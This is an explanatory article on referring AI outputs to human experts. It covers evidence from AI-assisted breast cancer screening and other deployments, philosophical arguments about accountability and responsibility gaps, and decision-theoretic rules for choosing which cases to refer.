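# Referring AI Outputs to Human Experts for Accountable Decisions

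## What does it mean to refer an AI output to an expert?

Many organisations let an AI system score, sort or recommend, and leave the final decision on some or all cases to a doctor, caseworker or other expert. Referral means sending a case from the AI system to that expert for a decision. Computer scientists often call this "deferral". When an AI output takes effect only after a person has decided on the case, people say there is a "human in the loop". The two main reasons organisations give for referral are that an expert may catch the system's errors and that somebody stays accountable, meaning a person must explain the decision, answer questions about it and bear consequences if it was wrong. Police forces, insurers and welfare offices all refer cases this way, but the best evidence on how well it works comes from medicine, especially breast cancer screening.

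### One mammogram, from score to decision

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,356 women screened at a German unit that ran a commercial AI program, Transpara, alongside its radiologists. Two radiologists independently read one 69-year-old woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) without seeing Transpara's result, and neither rated it suspicious. Transpara marked a spot in her left breast and scored it 64 out of 100. Any spot that scores 60 or more gives the whole examination a 10, the highest score on a scale from 1 to 10. In this study, every examination that scored 10 went to a consensus conference, where the two radiologists and a programme director looked at the images together. At hers, they saw distorted tissue at the marked spot and sent her for more imaging. Tissue analysis then confirmed an invasive cancer.

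This example has all the parts of a referral system. The model is Transpara's neural network, which turns an image into a score. The threshold is a score of 60, which separates a 10 from everything below it. The routing rule determines where a case goes on either side of the threshold. Here it sent every 10 to the conference, along with any mammogram that either radiologist had rated suspicious. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* calls such a rule a gating function. The experts were the two readers and the director, who had to decide whether to recall the woman for tests or let her come back for routine screening in two years.

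The last part is the record, which is easy to neglect. In its checklist on human intervention, the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), says oversight should be "clearly defined, properly documented". The German study shows one practical reason. Its data kept each radiologist's rating separate from the software's score, so Lehnen and colleagues could establish that ten of the 115 cancers had been found only by the software, which a record of only the conference's verdict would not have shown.

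### Counting the errors

A flag is a mark the AI puts on a case to tell the expert that it needs attention. If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the software's results in the German study look like this:

| | Cancer confirmed | No cancer confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 10) | 102 true positives | 1,121 false positives | 1,223 |
| Not flagged (score 1–9) | 13 false negatives | 14,120 true negatives | 14,133 |
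| Total | 115 | 15,241 | 15,356 |

A false positive is a flag on a healthy woman, and a false negative is a cancer that the software did not flag. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flagged, which was 88.7% (102 of 115). Specificity is the share of healthy women it did not flag, which was 92.6% (14,120 of 15,241).

Cancer is so rare in screening that, even at that high specificity, the software produced eleven false positives for every cancer it flagged. Much of the experts' work was dismissing these. Of the 1,223 women flagged, the conference recalled only 424, including all 102 who had cancer. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that a modified rule, which included some of the 9s and excluded some of the weaker 10s, would have raised sensitivity to 93.0% but also increased the number of women flagged to 1,759.

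These figures overstate how well the radiologists and the software detected cancer, because the study did not follow the women for long enough to see which cancers surfaced later. A tumour that both radiologists and the software missed is counted as a true negative, and a flagged cancer that the conference wrongly dismissed is counted as a false positive. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. With these included, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The trial tested radiologists and software working together, so its results can't be compared directly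 with the table above.

A model's score is well calibrated if it works as a probability: of all the cases scored at 0.8, 80% turn out to be positive. Transpara's scale of 1 to 10 instead ranks examinations by suspicion, with roughly a tenth of them at each number, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* of the software. A 10 therefore means "among the most suspicious tenth". In the German study, only 8.3% of the women with a 10 had a confirmed cancer, so a doctor who read that score as near-certainty would have been wrong about eleven times in twelve. Scores on the finer scale can be misread in the same way. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that the vendor expects 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the band from 75 to 98, a risk of about 17%.

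### Four ways to divide the cases

The deployer, meaning the hospital, insurer or agency that uses the system, decides who reviews which cases when it chooses a routing rule; the model does not decide this. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies, five of which used the same version of the Transpara software, in very different ways. In Córdoba, the radiologists saw the software's marks while they read, but they alone decided whom to recall. In a Danish simulation, the software cleared every examination that scored below 5 and recalled women with scores at the very top of the scale, both without a human reader. In MASAI, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

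Sorting by who looks at which cases gives four arrangements.

**The expert decides every case with AI advice.** In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers saw the rating when they made the custody decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, in which the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, from a human-first one, in which the person commits to a provisional answer before seeing it. People are faster and more confident in the AI-first workflow, but they rely less on wrong recommendations in the human-first one.

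**The AI decides some cases and refers the rest.** DERM is a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway, according to NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for England's health service. The AI's coverage is the share of cases it decides without a person. Patients in those cases have no human in the loop, even if the service as a whole is described as having one. A clinic can also have a health professional do a second read, which puts a person back in the loop. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes NICE's approval as conditional, for three years, while more evidence is gathered.

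**The AI ranks all cases and the expert gives more time to some.** MASAI's split between one reader and two is an example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version in PRAIM, a study of 12 German screening sites. The software tagged more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists still read them, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag.

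**The expert decides first, and the decision is reviewed if the AI's output differs.** PRAIM also included this arrangement, which it called the "safety net". When a radiologist called an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The 69-year-old woman's case also followed this arrangement, but the disagreement led to a conference instead of an alert.

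The fourth arrangement also works outside imaging. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks a clinician's notes in the background and returns green, yellow or red. Clinicians can ignore a yellow but must open a red before continuing, though the decision stays with them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The research team came largely from Penda and from OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

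A later randomised trial in the same clinics was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found treatment failure within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and in 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. Failures were rarer than the team had expected, so a modest benefit remains possible. Part of the explanation may be that clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases and not at all in 232.

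### Before, during or after

"Human oversight" is a broader term than "human in the loop". The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies it to a person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It treats the period before an output takes effect as the most important. When an expert must decide before that point, the output does not take effect if the expert does nothing. For example, no recall letter goes out until the conference has met.

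A monitored system keeps acting unless a person interrupts it. Writers on autonomous weapons call this a human *on* the loop. The safety driver of an Uber test car had this role in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car did not need her approval for anything, and it killed a pedestrian while she was watching a television show on her phone.

An appeal comes after a decision has been made, and the decision stands until somebody contests it. Online platforms mostly moderate content this way. European law requires qualified staff to be involved, but only after the initial decision, which software may have made (Verfassungsblog, 2025). An appeal can correct a mistake, but only for people who know about the decision and have the energy to contest it.

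Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that "human in the loop" sometimes refers to people who supervise a model's training. That is not the sense used here. Machine learning engineers use the phrase for people who label examples or correct a model's answers while the model is being built. Transpara's developers, for example, trained it on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with cancers confirmed by biopsy. The doctors who made those diagnoses helped to make the model, but they had no say in the decision about the woman in Germany.

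### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

The worry that a human check may fail is much older than modern AI. Part of it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made a different argument, which applies even to an operator without this bias. She observed that engineers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

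People do both jobs badly, for reasons that have little to do with effort. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like an inexperienced one in an emergency. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

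Her most serious point is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task." If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The problem of time pressure mostly does not carry over to referral, because a radiologist can look at a still image for as long as the clinic's schedule allows, but the problem of attention does. In the AI group of PRAIM, doctors confirmed a cancer in about one examination in 155 overall. Among the examinations that the software had tagged normal, they confirmed 20 in 154,891, or about one in 7,700, so a radiologist who read only those could work for months without finding a cancer.

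The German study gives some ground for disagreeing with Bainbridge about the impossible task. Transpara's sensitivity was 88.7%, compared with 76.5% for the average single radiologist, so by Bainbridge's reasoning the radiologists should not have been checking it. Yet the pairs of radiologists found all 13 cancers that the software had failed to flag, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A weaker reader can still correct a stronger one when the two miss different things. But these radiologists had formed their opinions before they saw the software's score, which Bainbridge's operators could not do because they were watching a machine that was already running the plant.

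## Why should a person answer for the decision?

Suppose that screening software finds every cancer that radiologists find, and more. Nobody would need a radiologist to catch its errors, but many people would still want a doctor to make the decision, because they want somebody to answer for it. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, a Queen's University article that draws on interviews with two researchers there, ends with this view: "automated systems don't take responsibility. People do."

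This slogan is hard to dispute, but it is an incomplete argument for referral because "responsibility" covers several things, some of which don't require an expert on each case.

### Four parts of accountability

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: blame for wrongdoing, the duty to explain oneself to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. For referral, it helps to divide responsibility slightly differently, by what a patient or claimant might demand after a bad decision. They might want reasons, a correction, a penalty for whoever was at fault, and some assurance that it won't happen again.

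One argument for having a person answer for the decision is that a person can give reasons for it. The doctors at the German conference could tell the 69-year-old woman what they had seen in her breast, whereas the software could only offer a mark and a score. A language model can write out fluent reasons, but they may not describe what actually produced the output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that even a doctor may be unable to explain her own diagnosis to the patient if she relies on an opaque system. A hospital, though, can give reasons without the original expert if it has a record that another member of staff can read and explain.

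Correction means that somebody can reopen the decision and change it. Software can process a case again and may give a different answer, but the patient needs someone with the authority to overturn the first one. Any organisation can set up an office to do this. The office doesn't need the expert who made the decision, and a new reviewer may well do better because they have no mistake of their own to defend.

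A machine can't bear blame or sanctions. Taking a program off the market hurts the company that sells it, but the program itself has no licence, income or reputation to lose, whereas a doctor has all three. Organisations fall somewhere in between, because a court can fine a hospital but can't imprison it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the phrase "no soul to blame and no body to kick" from the debate about robots and apply it to bureaucracies and companies.

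Having a named expert answer for decisions helps least with learning from errors. A radiologist who misses a tumour learns from it only if somebody tells her, perhaps two years later. The hospital holds the records, so its staff can notice when similar misses recur and change the threshold.

A hospital could therefore serve most of the purposes of accountability without naming an expert for each case, but no individual would have anything at stake.

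### The argument, premise by premise

People rarely write out the argument for a human decision in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. A serious decision about somebody needs a person who can answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for it.
3. The system's developers often cannot foresee the particular output, so they cannot fairly answer for it either.
4. Therefore a qualified person must decide the case.

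The claim about developers comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He observes that people follow a rule for ordinary machines. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator controls it and answers for the result. If the machine does something the manual doesn't provide for, the manufacturer answers. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame. Both parts of the rule depend on control. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives based on them.

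Machines that learn don't fit this rule. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its developers can't read as rules, so they can only run test cases and check the outputs. If the network keeps learning after installation, even those test results go out of date. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting times will approach an optimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias calls such cases, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, the responsibility gap.

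But Matthias did not conclude that an expert should decide. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers set it to assume cancer when the result is uncertain, so it rarely misses cancer but raises more false alarms. In a footnote, Matthias considers having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses this as a "trivial solution". The developers intended the program for places without a senior pathologist, and he argues that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it.

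Breast screening is a counterexample to his last point, because the German unit had two radiologists for every examination and still gained from the software. But he is right about systems meant to save expert time, because they save less time the more cases an expert checks.

The argument also has a logical gap. Its premises rule out holding the machine or its developers responsible, but not the hospital, which bought the software, chose the threshold and wrote the routing rule. The argument also works only if the expert who receives the case can answer for the decision, which is not always true.

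### How well the premises hold

Some bad outcomes can be dealt with without holding anyone responsible. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. A health service could treat missed cancers the same way and compensate patients from a fund without asking who was at fault.

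A fund would provide compensation, but it would not address the other reasons people want someone to answer. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims who have no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. The point about incentives seems stronger, but it supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument. Somebody must have a reason to take care, but it doesn't have to be the person who looked at the image.

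An AI system cannot take the blame for a decision, but it can partly meet the other requirements of answering for one, because it can supply material for an explanation and its developers can correct it. The argument for having a person answer still holds, because nobody proposes to punish the software.

The premise about developers is true of particular outputs but not of the error rate. No developer could have predicted which 13 women with cancer Transpara would fail to flag in the German study, but anyone with good test data could have predicted that it would miss about one cancer in ten. Matthias anticipated this reply. He writes that errors can still occur when 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, so the figure doesn't answer the question of responsibility.

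Matthias is right that a percentage doesn't explain the executive's half-hour wait. But installing a lift with a known failure rate is an ordinary human decision, made by somebody who knew the facts and could have chosen another lift. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he says that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lifts if it hides their dangers, and that in the lung cancer case "society as a whole" accepts the risk because it expects the benefits to be larger. But a patient can't ask "society as a whole" for an explanation, and in a real clinic a committee or a director accepted the risk.

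His argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning in use, and much screening software doesn't seem to do that. For example, researchers in several countries studied the same version of Transpara. A hospital can test a fixed version for as long as it likes before using it on patients.

### When the reviewer can't answer either

Matthias excuses the developer because she could not foresee or prevent the output. The same standard has to apply to the expert who signs off on it. A person can answer for a decision only if they had enough knowledge and time to judge it and could have decided otherwise.

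The German radiologists met all of these conditions. They had the images, they had formed their own view first, and they could dismiss a flag, as they often did. The clinicians at Penda Health could also ignore an alert. A benefits caseworker would meet none of the conditions if she had to approve 200 AI recommendations a day, could not see the data behind them, and had a manager who questioned her whenever she disagreed with one. Her signature would be on every file, but if it is unfair to blame the developer, it is also unfair to blame her.

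In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the title term for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a valid airspeed, so the pilots had to take over as a series of alarms went off. One pilot pulled the nose up, which put the plane into a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. The remedy is to push the nose down. But the plane had tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the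 nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Only further down did the stories mention that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish finds that US regulations also put the focus on the pilot. They make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it hands over on time and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can have failed under these rules.

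The pilots didn't understand what the plane was doing, so "limited control" is not quite the right description of what went wrong. Authority to override a machine is of little use to somebody who can't tell what it is doing. Once the autopilot had dropped out, the pilots had more direct control over the plane than on a normal flight. They could have decided otherwise, and a correct response in the first minute or so would have saved everybody. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, and the warnings misled them.

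On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The court pointed to known risks that the companies had not dealt with soon enough, including the icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Both companies said they would appeal again (Newsday, 2026), so the case still isn't settled. A moral crumple zone need not be permanent, but in this case it took 17 years for a court to place the blame on the companies instead of the pilots.

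Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The operators had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, the harm came to light slowly, and by the time the press took notice, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A missed cancer also comes to light slowly, which might protect the radiologist, but her reading of the image remains on file with her name on it.

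### Real control, or shared responsibility

One reply to Elish is that her cases are reasons to improve human control, not to abandon it. The best-known account of what better control would mean is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons but is meant to apply more widely. They observe that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person whose whole job is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

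The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and it must be true that the system would still do so in different circumstances. The paper's example of a failure is a program that tells photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program has learned only that wolves tend to stand in snow, so it seems to work perfectly but would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Screening software that had learned to recognise the scanner at a cancer hospital instead of the tumours would fail in the same way. Tracking also covers values. The developers of the lung cancer program thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, and the program behaves accordingly.

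The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can and can't do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but the condition isn't met because no one person understands both things. The same could happen between a software vendor and a radiology department.

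A person can have meaningful control over a decision and still make a bad one. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful control, and he is to blame because he has it.

Other writers would spread the responsibility instead of assigning it to one person. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing it as the answer to opaque medical AI. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in hospitals, where nobody has clearly allocated the work of checking, monitoring and correcting AI systems. It offers a framework that allocates this work over the whole life of a system, including the investigation of incidents and redress for patients.

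This is fairer than leaving everything with the radiologist, but it runs into a problem much older than AI. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can point to the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Sharing helps only if each share has a name on it: the vendor answers for the test results it published, the programme director for the threshold, and the radiologist for what she could see in the image. (Courts may divide legal liability along other lines.)

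### The patient nobody looked at

Every case discussed so far has had a reviewer, but many referral systems save time by not referring some cases. The argument for a human decision is hardest to defend in those cases.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and lets the software clear 60,000 of them without a radiologist reading their scans. If cancers were as rare among these women as in the examinations tagged normal in PRAIM (about one in 7,700), about eight of them would go home with a cancer that a radiologist would have found. This rough figure leaves out cancers that radiologists would also have missed.

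It is unclear who answers to these eight women. The radiologists never saw their images, the developers could not have known which eight women would be affected, and software can't be held accountable. Patients whose skin lesions DERM clears without a second read are already in this position.

If the accountability argument is sound, the programme can satisfy it either by assigning a person to every case, which gives up much of the saving, or by naming a person who answers for the threshold.

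Setting a threshold fits the conditions for responsibility better in some ways than reading a mammogram does. The person who sets it can know the error rates in advance, has weeks to think about them and has real alternatives. In the German study, for example, the modified rule that Lehnen and colleagues calculated would have flagged five more cancers, but it would have required flagging 536 more women. Somebody has to choose between the two rules, and that person can explain the choice.

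Screening programmes already work like this in other respects. The German programme invites women every two years, and some tumours will surface between screenings. No radiologist decides on those tumours individually. The people who chose the two-year interval answer for it, and can defend or change it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar position about autonomous weapons. Some critics of these weapons insist that a human operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that a commander who follows a proper targeting procedure before releasing the weapon has enough control, even if nobody is involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person close to the event in time or space. But they doubt that today's commanders qualify. A commander would have to understand the weapon's accuracy and software,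 whether it can operate within the law in that particular place, and whether anyone could switch it off in time, and a written procedure that requires this understanding doesn't provide it.

The person who set the threshold can explain the rule to the woman whose cancer went undetected, but can't explain why the software missed her particular tumour. A radiologist could at least have said "I looked, and I didn't see it". Many patients would probably prefer that answer, although it leaves them no better off medically.

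How much it matters that a person answers for each decision depends on what is being decided. A suspect whom the Durham police keep in custody should hear reasons specific to him from someone who considered his case and could have released him. Error rates don't give him those reasons, so a person needs to consider every custody case. A woman with a clear mammogram has not lost her liberty, and she mostly needs the screening programme to miss as few cancers as possible. If sending every examination to a human reader didn't reduce the number of missed cancers, or increased it, as some critics of human review expect, it would be enough for a named person to answer for the threshold.

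The person named as responsible also needs control over how the software is used. By default, no one sees the cancers it misses in patients it clears, so she needs radiologists to read a sample of the cleared examinations, and she needs to be told about cancers that surface later. She also needs the power to lower the threshold, or to switch the software off if the misses rise. If only the vendor can do that, the hospital has just shifted the blame from the radiologist to her, without giving her the means to prevent the errors.

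## How does a system choose which cases to refer?

The person accountable for a threshold also has to decide which measure to apply it to. The German screening unit used the software's suspicion score, but organisations can choose cases in other ways, some of which don't need a score.

### Simple rules and what they miss

An organisation can refer cases by their stakes. A police force might send every custody decision to an officer and leave parking fines to software. The public can easily understand such a rule, and it has a person decide the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. But a serious case isn't always difficult, so experts spend much of their time confirming answers that were already right. Meanwhile, nobody checks the small cases, where a £50 error repeated across 100,000 claims costs £5 million.

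A system can also refer cases by type of decision. An insurer might let software approve claims but refer every refusal, because refusals hurt customers. Its staff can then correct wrongful refusals, but they never see wrongful approvals. When DERM, the skin lesion program, is used without a second read, the more dangerous error goes unchecked, because doctors can correct its false alarms but not the cancers it labels benign.

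A system can also refer cases that look unfamiliar. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection ("rejecting" a case means declining to answer it). A filter compares each new case with the training data and refers it if it differs too much, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the population has changed. A hospital can add such a filter to any model, because the filter doesn't use the model's output. For the same reason, the filter can't pick out ordinary-looking cases that the model gets wrong.

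A system can refer cases on which the model has low confidence, which the survey calls ambiguity rejection. More training data doesn't always remove this kind of uncertainty, because two conditions may look the same on an image or the model may be too simple for the pattern. The rule also relies on the confidence score, and models can be confidently wrong. The program that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them would probably give a husky in the snow a very high wolf score. A novelty filter wouldn't flag that photograph either, since snow was common in the training set.

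An organisation can catch some confident errors by running two or more models and referring the cases on which they disagree. A mistake that one model makes by chance is less likely to appear in another. But models trained on the same images and labels tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes a wrong answer look trustworthy.

Deployers can combine these rules, but most of them need a threshold. Someone has to decide how large a claim, how unusual an image or how low a confidence score must be before the case is referred.

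### What a referral costs and saves

The standard way to set that number goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rule for rejecting cases and the trade-off between errors and rejections. In the simplest version, every error carries the same penalty, and every referral carries a fixed fraction of that penalty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states that the system should then refer a case when the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 minus that fraction. If the penalty for a referral is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should refer a case whenever that probability is below 90%.

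In medicine, one kind of error is usually much worse than the other. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives a version of Chow's rule for errors that differ in severity, with two thresholds instead of one.

Suppose a missed disease costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 5 and a referral costs 1. Suppose also that the expert is never wrong. The model gives a patient a probability *p* of having the disease, and the system has three options:

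- Clearing the patient costs 100*p* on average, because the patient has the disease with probability *p*.
- Declaring disease costs 5(1 − *p*) on average, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − *p*.
- Referring the patient costs 1.

Referral has a lower expected loss than clearing when *p* is above 0.01, and a lower expected loss than declaring disease when *p* is below 0.80. The system should therefore refer everyone whose *p* is between 0.01 and 0.80.

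A rule based only on the model's confidence would wrongly clear patients in this range. For a patient with a 3% probability of disease, the model's confidence that they are healthy is 97%, so the rule would not refer them. But clearing such patients leads to an average loss of 3 units each, compared with 1 for referring them.

The range also depends on the cost of a referral. Without referral, the system would switch from clearing patients to declaring disease at a probability of about 0.048, where either choice costs about 4.76 on average. If a referral cost more than that, the system should refer nobody, even to a perfect expert.

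Real experts make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 10% of disease and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. A referral now costs the original 1, plus 10*p* for missed disease (a tenth of 100*p*), plus 0.25(1 − *p*) for false alarms, for a total of 1.25 + 9.75*p*. Setting this equal to the cost of each alternative shows that referral now has the lowest cost when *p* is between about 0.014 and about 0.25.

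The lower limit has barely moved, but the upper one has fallen from 0.80 to 0.25. For a patient at 0.80, declaring disease carries an average loss of 1 unit, because only one such patient in five is healthy and a false alarm does little harm. Sending the patient to the expert now carries an average loss of 9.05 units, 8 of which come from the chance that she wrongly dismisses a real disease. As disease becomes more likely, the expected harm from a mistaken all-clear grows and the benefit of avoiding a false alarm shrinks. The expert's false alarms hardly affect the upper limit, which would still be about 0.79 if she made only those errors and never missed a disease.

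This calculation assumes that the expert misses the same share of disease at every score, and that her verdict replaces the model's. A hospital could avoid some of the loss by requiring a second opinion before anyone dismisses a high-scoring case.

It also assumes that the system may declare disease without a person. The software in the German study could not recall a woman by itself. If a system can only clear or refer cases, there is no upper limit, and it should refer everyone above 0.014.

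One practical weakness of Chow's rule is that somebody has to put a number on each cost. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that this can be hard for the cost of referral itself. The cost of a missed disease is at least as contentious, and the thresholds are sensitive to it. With a perfect expert, doubling that cost halves the lower threshold, so a disputed value judgment affects how many patients a doctor sees. However, any threshold implies some such cost, and using the formula requires people to state it.

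The rule's other weakness is that it needs true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Grandvalet and colleagues point out that the estimates only have to be accurate near the two thresholds. In the example, the estimates must distinguish a risk of 0.005 from one of 0.02, but they don't need to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. A ranking such as Transpara's scale of 1 to 10 can't be used in the formula until someone has worked out the cancer rate at each score.

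### Limits on errors and on expert time

Deployers who can't agree on costs can instead set a target for something easier to measure, such as the error rate. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) evaluates such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on this curve. A deployer can set a maximum error rate and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate.

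Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 200 cases on which it is least confident. If the system refers those 200, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20 in 800, or 2.5%, half the original error rate.

Selective risk can improve while total errors rise, because it leaves out errors on the referred cases. If the expert gets 40 of the 200 referred cases wrong, the model and expert together make 60 errors, ten more than the model would have made alone.

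It also leaves out the penalty for referral. Grandvalet and colleagues compared rules on a medical dataset called Liver, counting each error as 1 and each referral as 0.45. One rule referred 34.5% of cases and made 15.4 errors per 100 cases. Another referred only 7.9% and made 25.2 errors per 100. The first rule made about 10 fewer errors per 100 cases, but its extra referrals added about 12 to its total. The two rules' average totals were 30.9 and 28.8 per 100 cases, a small difference given how much the results varied between trials.

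Expert time is often the tightest limit. Suppose four patients have disease probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the fallible expert from the earlier example has time for two of them. All four are within the range where referral pays, so the thresholds don't settle the matter. What counts is how much each referral saves compared with the best the system could do alone:

| Disease probability | Best choice without the expert | Cost of that choice | Cost of referral | Saving |
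|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Clear | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | Declare disease | 4.75 | 1.74 | 3.01 |
| 0.10 | Declare disease | 4.50 | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | Declare disease | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |

The expert should see the patients at 0.05 and 0.10, which saves 5.29 units. Sending her the two with the highest risk would save only 3.08.

If the software can't declare disease by itself, it must clear every patient it doesn't refer. The saving from referral then rises with the patient's risk, so the expert should instead see the patients with risks of 0.10 and 0.20. This is why it makes sense for screening programmes to send their highest scores to doctors, although the same policy would waste expert time in a system that could act on those scores directly.

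In practice, cases arrive one at a time, so a system can't compare a whole year's patients before choosing which to refer. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that the best policy under a limit on referrals is to set a threshold on the saving itself, at the level that keeps the share of referrals within the limit. In this example, any threshold between 0.80 and 2.28 would pick the right two patients.

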